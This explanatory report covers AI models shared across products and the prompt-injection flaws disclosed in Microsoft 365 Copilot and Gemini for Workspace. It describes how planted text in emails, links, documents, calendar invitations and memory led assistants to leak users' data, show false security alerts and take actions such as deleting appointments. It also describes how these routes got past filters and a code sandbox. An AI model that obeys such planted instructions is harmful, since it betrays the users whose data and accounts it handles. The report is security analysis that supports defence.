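# One AI model inside many consumer products: the effects on safety

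## How one model comes to sit inside many products

A shared model is one trained AI model, or a family of closely related models, that a company uses in many products. Google's Gemini models write the summaries at the top of search results, help draft documents and answer questions in a separate app. Microsoft's Copilot assistant works inside Word, Excel and Outlook. Apple builds its models into the iPhone's operating system, where other companies' apps can use them too. Each is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces a reply piece by piece.

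Training an AI model costs much more than adding it to another product, so companies reuse the models they have. Each reuse creates a new surface, meaning a place where people or content reach the model. Examples include an email summary button, a search page and a developer interface (API), through which other companies' software sends the model requests. Each surface brings its own users, documents and connected software into contact with the same model. A flaw in the model therefore affects every surface, as does a repair.

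### From trained weights to a button

People outside the company that trained the model use it only as part of a served system, in which the model is one of several layers.

| Layer | What it is | Which surfaces share it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The billions of numbers that training sets and that determine the model's output | Every surface that runs the same model |
| Safety tuning | Further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and handle sensitive ones with care | Every surface that runs the same model, because the tuning changes the weights themselves |
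| Add-on weights (adapters) | A small set of extra numbers, trained for one task and loaded beside the main weights | Usually one feature |
| Hidden instructions | Text that tells the model what its job is, placed ahead of the user's request | Usually one surface |
| Retrieval | Software that fetches documents, emails or web pages and puts them before the model | One surface, or several that search the same store |
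| Tools | Other software that the model operates through structured commands, or tool calls | One surface, or several with the same connections |
| Guardrails | Filters outside the model that check what goes in or comes out | Varies: one filter for the whole company, or one for each surface |

Suppose a user presses a button to summarise an email thread. The product's software combines the hidden instructions, the thread, perhaps some related documents from retrieval, and the user's request into one text. A guardrail may scan this text. The model then produces either words for the screen or a tool call, which ordinary software carries out. A second guardrail may check the output before the user sees anything.

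The model maker is the company that trains the shared model, and the integrator is the company or team that builds it into a product. In Gmail, Google fills both roles. In a small developer's travel app that sends its requests to Gemini, Google does the safety tuning and the developer writes the hidden instructions, each without the other's involvement.

Even within one company, products vary in how much they share. Apple describes its third generation of models as a family of five, built with Google, of which two run on the device and three on servers. All five began from a common foundation and were then specialised. After that came supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. The image model handles general editing by itself and loads adapters for particular features in the Photos app. For safety, Apple adds further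 training in many languages and a guardrail model for each language. A weakness in the common foundation could appear in all five models, while one that arose during specialisation might stay in a single model. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* relays a Bloomberg report that Apple's largest model derives from a version of Gemini that Google licenses to Apple, so the family may include models from more than one company.

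### How many people the models reach

The companies' figures count different things, and nobody can add them up, since one person may use several products.

Google's figures are the largest. As of May, over 2.5 billion people a month saw AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Search, and over 1 billion used AI Mode, a conversational form of Search, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*. By late October the Gemini app had also passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Traffic through Google's developer interfaces had more than quadrupled over the same year, to nearly 32 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. Google also counts 13 products with more than a billion users each. It could spread Gemini to all of them, but the count doesn't establish that they all run it. The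 list in Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026) includes Authenticator, an app that generates login codes.

Microsoft mostly counts licences. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported 470 million paid seats for the company's office suite, Microsoft 365, in October 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million seats with the full Copilot licence in July, about double the 15 million that Foley (2026) reported in January. Foley adds that "multiples more" of the suite's subscribers used Copilot Chat, which needs no extra licence. Microsoft's broadest figure dates from October 2025, when it claimed 900 million monthly users of AI features across all its products, of whom 150 million used one of its Copilots. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) noted that the company gave no newer user count with its October 2026 results.

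Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, which is an upper bound on the number that can run its models, since many are too old or too small. According to Cult of Mac, the company also said that most iPhone owners use Apple Intelligence, its name for the features built on these models, though the claim probably covers only the iPhones that can run them. Apps from other companies extend the reach of the on-device model, because their developers have had direct access to it since 2025 through a programming framework that Apple (2025) introduced that year.

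### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the hidden instructions, the retrieved email and the user's request as a single sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, and training can teach the model to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the weighting is a learned tendency that no separate software enforces. Every earlier token can influence the next one the model produces, so the model can end up following an instruction written in an email.

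Older software had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes them. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never interprets a surname as a command. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy, but a language model cannot receive instructions and data separately. "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens," writes Willison (2025) in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The model is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language, so its makers cannot simply remove that ability.

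In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. Until early 2023, most research assumed this case, in which users mainly attacked their own sessions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named a second kind, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who never uses the product plants instructions in material that the model will later read for somebody else. The attacker might put the text on a web page for a search to find, or email it to the victim. The team demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran OpenAI's GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built. The harms they identified included data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that spread from one user's assistant to the next. They also warned that if several applications share a memory, an instruction that enters through one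 of them can resurface in another.

Those demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how often it would succeed. Willison lists cases in more than a dozen products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and others between April 2023 and June 2025, which suggests that the problem was not limited to the products of 2023.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks the model into breaking its maker's rules. (Greshake and colleagues use "prompt injection" more loosely, for both.) The difference matters to developers who build products on the model, because an injected instruction harms their own users. A jailbroken chatbot that recites something dangerous mainly embarrasses the model maker, and developers may reasonably regard that as someone else's problem.

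Willison also says that injected instructions can steal data from a system that combines access to private data, contact with untrusted content and a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A single connection can supply more than one part of it. An inbox, for example, holds private data and accepts text from any stranger who knows the address. Scientific American applied Willison's test to Apple's new Siri, which has all three parts. It cited EchoLeak, a data-stealing attack that researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, as a precedent.

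The test covers only theft. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied assistants that recommend products and offer help unasked. A seller who controlled only the content about its own product could get an otherwise honest assistant to argue for the seller, and the assistant used what it knew about the user to persuade them. No private data left the system. The users were simulated, so how real shoppers would respond is unknown.

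Guardrails help less than their advertised rates suggest, because an attacker can try again. Some vendors claim to catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

### Counting the paths

A small calculation shows what a new surface adds. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real product.

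An assistant reads from four outside sources (incoming email, shared documents, calendar invitations and web pages). It can look into three private stores (the mailbox, the user's files and the address book) and send information out in two ways (by writing messages and by contacting websites). A path for stolen data needs one source, one store and one way out, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 paths. Connecting a fifth source, such as chat messages, adds 3 × 2 = 6 paths, for a total of 30.

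The same multiplication explains why Willison advises people to avoid the combination altogether. If any one of the three factors is zero, no path remains. It also helps explain why, as Willison observes, vendors usually repaired these flaws by blocking the exit. In the example, closing one of the two exits removes twelve paths, while cutting off one source removes six and takes a feature away from the user.

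If each path has a 1% chance of failing over some period and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 24 paths fails is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. With 30 paths, it is 26%. If a single weakness in the shared model instead determines whether all 24 fail, the chance of any failure drops to 1%, but all 24 fail together. On average, 0.24 paths fail in either case, but sharing makes incidents rarer and much larger. A company that could survive one leak but not 24 at once therefore has reason to prefer independent failures, even though at least one failure is then more likely.

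Real products fall somewhere in between. If half of each path's risk comes from the shared model and half from the path's own software, the chance of at least one failure is about 12%, including a 0.5% chance of total failure. The example also understates the risk, because attackers do not pick paths at random. Someone who finds a weakness in one path can try it on the others.

This gives a working distinction between flaws in the shared model and flaws in a single surface. A tendency to obey commands in retrieved text is a flaw in the model, so it appears wherever the model reads outside material, while a reply window that contacts any website named in the text is a flaw in one surface. If the model maker retrains the model to resist planted commands, every surface that runs the new version benefits, including those of integrators who never heard of the problem, though copies on phones have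 to wait for an update. If an integrator fixes its reply window, its own users are safer, but the model is just as likely to obey planted commands elsewhere.

Neither repair can replace the other. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an AI agent into seven somewhat different layers, from the model up to governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The argument depends heavily on the attack being confined, since Chu also notes that information crosses between layers in ways that are hard to inspect. Even so, a company that retrains its model has to check what each product connects to it.

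Products can share the software around a model without sharing the model itself. Microsoft told investors in July that it now keeps the surrounding software, context, memory and available actions separate from any one model family, so that "every model is substitutable". Millward reports that by October, 90% of Copilot queries used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task. Two people who press the same button may therefore get answers from different models, which limits how far a flaw in any one model can spread. But those models may all use the same retrieval and tools, and replacing the model would not fix a flaw in them. For Copilot, it is safer to ask what is shared at each layer than to assume a single model throughout.

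Researchers have also studied shared components in automated decisions about people. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled employers who rank job applicants. Each employer may gain by adopting the same, more accurate algorithm, but together they can end up with worse hires than if they had judged separately, even if the algorithm never suddenly breaks down. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with common components tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data reliably increased this overlap, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. Neither paper concerns attackers, so neither provides a number for the example above. The second gives a reason to doubt that a shared model always means shared failure, because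 what developers build on top of the model can change the outcome.

Three questions remain to be checked against actual products, experiments and laws. Does putting one model in many products give attackers more ways to influence it or take data out, or do shared defences keep up? Who is accountable when a deployed system causes harm, given that one company may have trained the model, another written its hidden instructions and a stranger supplied the text it read? And if a model declines a request in its maker's own chat app, does it still decline when the request comes through a developer interface, inside a document, or halfway through a task with tools?

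## Microsoft 365 Copilot and instructions hidden in emails and documents

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations as part of its office suite. It works in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook (email and calendar) and Teams (chat and meetings). It can also search an organisation's shared documents in SharePoint and each employee's own files in OneDrive. Copilot Personal is a separate consumer assistant that people use with a private Microsoft account. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in both products that let an outsider's text steer the assistant, usually to steal data.

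### Whose permissions Copilot uses

Copilot looks up an organisation's data with the signed-in employee's permissions, so it cannot summarise a payroll folder that the employee cannot open.

This rule keeps colleagues out of each other's files, but it does little against planted instructions. If a stranger's email leads Copilot to search a finance director's files, every permission check passes because the director is entitled to open them. The checks establish whose account Copilot is using, but not where the request came from. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy", because one party gave it authority and another uses that authority. Aim Security, the startup that found the first of the flaws below, calls the AI version an "LLM scope violation".

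How much an attacker can take therefore depends on what the victim can access. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, an attack called SearchLeak could reach any emails, calendar entries, meeting notes and indexed SharePoint or OneDrive files that the user had permission to open. Old mistakes in file sharing make this worse. A salary spreadsheet accidentally shared with the whole company may go unnoticed for years because few people know where to look, but an assistant that searches everything can find it. Varonis, the security company that discovered SearchLeak, advises organisations to tighten access so that Copilot indexes less, which would reduce the loss from a future flaw but not prevent one.

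### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot functioned before they found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and they published it that June. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, called EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot read the email in the course of its work, followed the instructions, collected internal data and hid the source of the instructions from the user.

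SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that links and images in Copilot's answer could automatically send the data to an outside server when they appeared on screen. Neither the user nor the organisation's administrators would have seen any sign of this. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack another case of the lethal trifecta.

The next disclosure concerned a flaw in Copilot Personal called Reprompt, which Varonis reported to Microsoft in August 2025 and Microsoft patched in January 2026. Taler (2026) explained in *Reprompt* that the victim had to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The usual advice to check where a link leads would not have helped.

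Taler then found that a similar attack, SearchLeak, worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product for organisations. Varonis made SearchLeak public in June 2026. It affected Enterprise Search, the part of Copilot that searches an organisation's data. The attack again took one click on a genuine Microsoft link, despite the extra guardrails that the business version is supposed to have. The most urgent targets were login codes and password-reset links in the victim's inbox, since these often stay valid for several minutes.

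In July 2026 a researcher disclosed a flaw that allowed instructions planted in a Word document to make Copilot copy them into other documents. Two attempted fixes reportedly failed, and it is unclear whether Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

CoSnitch, disclosed in August 2026, was another one-click attack on Copilot Personal. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Varonis's researchers found it largely by talking to Copilot. Each time Copilot declined a request, it explained why, and the explanations gradually revealed how its safeguards worked. If the victim had connected other services, such as Gmail or Google Drive, the attack could also reach data held outside Microsoft.

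In CoSnitch, a web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked Copilot to summarise the page. United Nations University warned that the instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. The user had to find and delete them by hand. This resembles the shared-memory risk that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023.

Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a government alert, lists only the consumer service as affected, and United Nations University says the attack did not work on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Notebookcheck reported that Microsoft had recently merged the consumer app with the subscription tier, so the two products may not remain as distinct.

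The latest disclosure, ReLeak, dates from 3 December 2026. It came from the team behind EchoLeak, which had joined the network security company Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim in September 2025. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the employee later asked an ordinary work question. They differed in how the data left:

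- **Images.** The browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer, and the servers of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, passed the data on.
- **Generated files.** Copilot created a document, and Microsoft's servers leaked the data when they processed the file in the background.
- **Code.** Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an isolated environment called a sandbox, sent the data out directly.

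The leak through generated files could happen after the conversation had ended. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests, the data left one to eight minutes later, even if the employee never opened the document. A guardrail that checked only the conversation would have missed the leak.

The table distinguishes failures that let the hidden instructions in from those that allowed data to leak. NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database. Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

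| Flaw and disclosure | Product | What the victim had to do | What failed on the way in | What failed on the way out | Reported and fixed | Severity score | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Nothing with the email | Copilot obeyed text in an email | Images and links loaded automatically | January 2025; fixed by June, after a first attempt in April | 9.3 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | None |
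| Reprompt, January 2026 | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Copilot accepted instructions from a link | — | August 2025; fixed January 2026 | — | — |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Click a link | Copilot accepted instructions from a link | A filter acted too late, and a browser rule trusted Bing | Report date —; fixed by 4 June 2026 | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (NVD) | None |
| Word document flaw, July 2026 | Copilot with Word | — | Copilot obeyed text in a document | — | Two fixes reportedly incomplete | — | — |
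| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Click a link | Copilot accepted instructions from a link; its memory kept planted text | — | December 2025; fixed 18 August 2026 | 8.8 (Microsoft) | None |
| ReLeak, images, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Copilot obeyed text in an email | Bing's servers passed data on | 29 July to 20 August 2026; fixed 15 November | — | None |
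| ReLeak, generated files, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Copilot obeyed text in an email | Background file processing contacted an outside server | 29 July to 20 August 2026; fixed 11 November | — | None |
| ReLeak, code, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Copilot obeyed text in an email | The sandbox's network isolation | 29 July to 20 August 2026; fixed 17 September | 8.6, raised from 7.4 | None |

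### Why one flaw gets different scores

The scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score. Four questions are about the attack: whether it works over a network, how difficult it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. One is about whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component. The last three are about how badly the attack damages confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data gets changed) and availability (the service stops working).

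For both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft and NVD agreed that the attack worked over a network, was easy to carry out, needed no account and caused a high loss of confidentiality. If the harm stays within the component and nothing else suffers, version 3.1 of the formula adds 3.595 points for the lost secrets to either of two amounts for ease of attack. That amount is 3.887 if the victim does nothing and 2.835 if the victim has to act. It then rounds up to one decimal place:

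- Victim does nothing: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which becomes 7.5.
- Victim has to act: 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which becomes 6.5.

SearchLeak received two scores, which differ on whether the victim had to act. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded that the victim did. The change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a database entry on the flaw, shows a second assessment four days later that recorded no action by the victim and so gave a higher score, 7.5. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) attributes the 7.5 to NVD. Microsoft's assessment better fits the attack Varonis described, which needed a click, although it also gives the company the lower score.

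The disagreement was reversed for EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated as more severe than NVD did. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists both scores. NVD gave the flaw 7.5, using the same calculation as above. Microsoft gave it 9.3 because it judged that the harm spread beyond the flawed component, which alone raises the score to 8.6, and that the attacker could also change some data.

It is hard to decide whether harm "spreads beyond the component" when an assistant works inside many products. An attack on Copilot that exposes a mailbox has spread if Copilot, Outlook and SharePoint are separate components, but not if they are all one service. Microsoft was inconsistent, recording a spread for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak, although both attacks used Copilot to reach the user's emails and files. SearchLeak's score would have been 7.4 if Microsoft had recorded a spread.

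The same arithmetic may explain why the score for ReLeak's code flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6. A flaw that causes a high loss of confidentiality beyond the component itself scores 7.4 if the victim has to act and 8.6 if not. The assessor probably first counted the employee's question to Copilot as an action by the victim, then decided that it was ordinary use. Other combinations of answers might give the same two scores.

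CoSnitch's severity score of 8.8 looks surprisingly high for a one-click attack on a consumer product. Microsoft classed the flaw as "information disclosure", but its advisory rated the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. If Microsoft had counted only the damage to confidentiality, the score would have been 6.5, the same as SearchLeak's. The planted memories could justify the integrity rating, but the availability rating is harder to explain because TechRadar's account mentions no loss of service.

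Microsoft assigns its "critical" label using a separate scale. It gave SearchLeak that label although the flaw's CVSS score was 6.5, which counts as medium. Anyone comparing these flaws would learn more from the individual CVSS answers than from the label or the total score.

### What failed in the model and what failed around it

In EchoLeak, ReLeak and the Word flaw, Copilot read material from outside and treated part of it as an instruction. This weakness is in the model itself. Because it remained, one team could find three new attacks a year after its first, and only needed new ways to get data out of Copilot.

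The one-click attacks reached the model by a different route, although the press also calls them prompt injection. In SearchLeak, the model received the text in the link as the user's own question rather than as part of an outside document. Even a model that always ignored commands in emails would probably have followed it, because it looked like a request from the user. The fault lay in a web page that treated the contents of a link as the user's words. Retraining the model would not fix that, but requiring the user to see and approve the request before it is sent might.

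Most of the known ways to get data out of Copilot used ordinary web features. EchoLeak relied on the fact that browsers load images automatically. SearchLeak did too, and got around two of Microsoft's protections. The first was a filter that made active content in Copilot's answer harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already begun to display it. The second was a rule that limited which websites could supply images, but it made an exception for Bing, whose servers could then fetch an address the attacker chose. Web developers have known about both kinds of mistake for years, and The Hacker News described SearchLeak as one AI-specific weakness combined with two old web bugs.

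Microsoft's engineers had a sensible reason to trust Bing, since it belongs to the same company. But the exception for Bing meant that a weakness in the search engine became a way to steal email through Copilot. The count in the previous section included only paths that were part of the assistant itself. Here the path ran through another product, and the team responsible for Copilot may not have known how Bing handled images. A company with many connected products has many such connections to check.

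ReLeak's other two ways of getting data out used abilities that make Copilot more useful: creating files and running code to analyse a spreadsheet. Antipov notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that code in the sandbox cannot send or receive network traffic, but the researchers broke that isolation. This was a conventional engineering failure that could affect any service that runs other people's code. The same code interpreter is available to assistants that customers build with two other Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio. Nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to those assistants, but a shared tool could spread a weakness between products even if they used different models.

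If Copilot had reliably ignored commands in the material it read, EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks would have failed at the start, whatever exits for data were open. Closing one exit stops only the attacks that use it. Fixing the model would therefore achieve more, but developers do not know how to do so in a way that works every time, whereas a programmer can block a known exit completely. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that a lasting solution would require either models that better separate instructions from data or mandatory controls in the applications around them.

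### Misleading summaries and a bug without an attacker

Planted text can do harm without any data leaving the organisation. In 2026 the security company Permiso reported that such text becomes more credible when it appears in the assistant's own summary. An employee who would distrust a stranger's email about an expired password may believe the same warning when Copilot displays it in Microsoft's typeface, beside accurate information about other messages. Blocking images or outside servers does not prevent this, because the attack only needs to display text that persuades the employee to act, for instance by calling a false support number. Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with sellers' product content.

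Early in 2026, Copilot also reportedly summarised emails that their senders had marked confidential, although nobody had attacked it. Organisations use such labels to keep sensitive material away from certain software, even when the employee is allowed to read it. Copilot could therefore check the employee's permissions correctly and still ignore the label. Better resistance to planted instructions would not have prevented this. The bug also matters for attacks, because Microsoft offers labels as one way to limit what an attacker could reach through Copilot, and they can't do that if the software ignores them in normal use.

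### Microsoft's defences and what the disclosures say about them

In July 2025, a few weeks after EchoLeak became public, the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, published an account of how Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection. The company uses several layers of defence because it assumes that any one of them may fail.

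Some of Microsoft's defences try to stop the model from obeying planted instructions. Microsoft gives the model its own hidden instructions on how to treat outside content, and uses spotlighting to mark that content so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. A guardrail called Prompt Shields tries to recognise planted instructions before they take effect. All of these defences work only some of the time, as MSRC acknowledged, because they depend on how a model or classifier responds to particular wording.

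The remaining layers limit the damage when the model does follow a hidden instruction. Microsoft blocks known ways of sending data out, asks for the user's consent before certain actions, and lets organisations restrict sensitive material through labels and permissions. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so clever wording cannot override them, but they cover only the cases their designers anticipated.

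The disclosures showed gaps in both kinds of defense. According to Faisal, Cato found that Microsoft's filters against planted instructions failed to block any of the three ReLeak attacks. Cato's team had looked for attacks that worked, so this result does not show how many others the filters stopped. Among the fixed rules, the restriction on images had an exception for Bing, and the sandbox did not isolate code as promised. Gruss had made a similar observation about EchoLeak, which got through even though Microsoft had tried to block it at several points.

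Microsoft has typically responded to the disclosures by repairing the flaw on its own servers, announcing that customers do not need to do anything, and publishing a short record. After EchoLeak, it thanked Aim, said that no customers had been affected and promised further layers of defence. Microsoft says it published the records for SearchLeak and CoSnitch "to provide further transparency", but they name the affected product but not the model, so customers cannot tell whether the attacks would have failed against a different model. The records also do not explain the repairs, and TechRadar could only speculate about how Microsoft had fixed CoSnitch.

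When Microsoft repairs Copilot on its own servers, every customer gets the fix without installing anything, which is useful for a product with this many users. Until then, every customer is exposed. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, which Gruss called "on the (very) high side". He attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, since the right teams had to get involved and learn about it. Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May.

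Later repairs to Microsoft 365 Copilot were faster. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, so Microsoft needed between four and seven weeks to fix the code flaw and roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to fix the other two. Repairs to Copilot Personal took longer, at about five months for Reprompt and about eight for CoSnitch. In the CoSnitch advisory, Microsoft credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel, who works at Microsoft. If the three found the flaw separately, it was not especially hard to discover, and a criminal might also have found it during those eight months.

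No one is known to have used these attacks against real victims, though this is unconfirmed for Reprompt and the Word flaw. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, though it made that assessment three days after the disclosure. Microsoft listed SearchLeak and CoSnitch as not exploited, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak when it published.

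This is good news, but victims of a zero-click attack would have had little chance of noticing it. EchoLeak left no visible sign, and the Bing routes sent data through Microsoft's servers, which a customer's security staff cannot inspect. Microsoft is best placed to search for past attacks, but it has not explained in its public records how thoroughly it did so.

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that a year after EchoLeak "too little progress has been made". Cato has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products for securing AI assistants and agents, and Aim was already offering protective measures to clients when it announced EchoLeak. Varonis sells data security too. Commercial interest may influence which flaws such companies look for and how alarming they make them sound, but it is little reason to doubt that the flaws were real, because Microsoft confirmed and repaired them.

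The best evidence for Cato's view is that the Bing route returned. Microsoft had dealt with SearchLeak by 4 June 2026. Between eight and eleven weeks later, Cato reported a similar route through Bing that, unlike SearchLeak, did not need a click. Either the repair was too narrow, or Microsoft did not check closely enough for related weaknesses. The Next Web's article on SearchLeak had gone further, arguing that EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak had each bypassed protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. That claim is less well supported, because Reprompt affected a different product from EchoLeak and its instructions came in by a different route.

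However, Microsoft had given Copilot new abilities in the meantime, and two of the three ReLeak attacks depended on them. The company was defending a larger product than in 2025, so the same number of flaws, or even a few more, would not show that its defences had not improved. ReLeak's researchers also had better tools. Antipov reports that they directed AI agents that generated tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, whereas Aim's team had needed about three months to understand the product before finding EchoLeak. Both Microsoft and criminals can run such agents against Copilot.

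Cato's verdict is therefore convincing about the model's tendency to follow instructions in what it reads, which Microsoft's filters did not stop in either 2025 or 2026. It is less convincing about the risk to customers, which also depends on how quickly Microsoft closes the routes by which data can leave and how many attacks its defences stop. The disclosures give some evidence that Microsoft is closing those routes faster, but none that its defences are stopping more attacks.

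## Google's defence of Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Calendar

Gemini works inside Google's office suite, Workspace, much as Copilot works inside Microsoft 365. A side panel in Gmail, Docs, Slides and Drive answers questions about the user's mail and files, and the separate Gemini app can read the same material and the user's calendar. Strangers can put text into all of these by sending an email, sharing a file or inviting the user to a meeting, so Google has to defend one family of models in many places. Its published accounts show which defences cover every product and which ones engineers must add to each.

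### The findings that prompted the work

HiddenLayer, an AI security company, tested Gemini in Gmail, Slides and Drive in 2024. Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, reported that a planted email made Gemini tell a Gmail user that their password had been stolen and that they should change it on a fake Google page. In Slides, planted text took over the summary of a presentation. In Drive, the same text in one file sometimes changed Gemini's summary of another, even when the planted file was shared from another person's account. Google marked the Gmail report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave a similar answer about Slides.

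The false password warning reappeared in July 2025. In *Phishing For Gemini*, Figueroa (2025) described a submission to 0din, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems. Invisible text in an email could make Gemini end its summary with a security alert that seemed to come from Google. 0din rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk, but each victim had to ask for a summary and act on the alert. Figueroa wrote that the technique also applied to Docs, Slides and Drive search, though the published demonstration covered only Gmail.

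Google replied that it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links does not stop a false alert that gives a phone number. TechRepublic's *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* reported no verified use of the attack against real victims.

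In both cases, Gemini only displayed misleading text. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that planted text could also make it take actions. They described 14 attack scenarios and demonstrated most of them on their own accounts, usually with a calendar invitation. Gemini deleted appointments, revealed meeting titles and email subjects to an outside website, started a video call that showed the user, and opened the windows of a flat through its smart-home controls. The victim only had to ask about upcoming meetings or recent emails and continue the conversation.

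Google had tried to prevent this kind of spread. Gemini used a separate agent for each service, such as Calendar or Home, and only a central model, the orchestrator, could start an agent. Each agent kept its working material private. But the orchestrator read whatever an agent reported back, including the planted text, and could then start a different agent. A calendar invitation could therefore lead the Home agent to open a window, even though the Calendar agent had no control over windows. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android, which allows Gemini to launch them.

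Nassi and colleagues rated the scenarios with a method adapted from car security. The impact of an attack was its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. Its likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For most of the attacks, the descriptions in the paper imply these scores:

- 3 for needing only ordinary equipment
- 2 for needing a computer science graduate's skills
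- 3 for being possible at any time
- 2 for needing the victim's email address
- 3 for taking less than a day to prepare
- 2 for relying on something users often do

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counted as "very likely". These scores measure how easy an attack is, not whether criminals are trying it.

The headline result was that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but the paper's list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The higher figure may count the video call twice, because the researchers started it both by invitation and by email. That would make it 11 out of 15, or 73%.

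Google took this report more seriously than HiddenLayer's. The researchers submitted it in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June it described a "focused, high-priority effort" that had added user confirmations, stricter handling of links and better detection of planted instructions. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on live products.

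### What every product gets and what each one needs

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four ways Google looks for new attacks. Its own specialists attack the products, software generates and refines attacks automatically, outside researchers report flaws for rewards, and staff follow public disclosures. Google's security teams then reproduce each attack, record it in a central catalogue and assign it to whoever must deal with it. An attack on Gmail can become a test for Docs, so all the products benefit from this work.

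A tool called Simula then writes variants of each attack. Google trains its defences on some of them and holds others back for testing. This process also serves every product. But the held-back variants come from the same known attacks as the training examples, so a good score mainly shows that a defence can handle new versions of those attacks.

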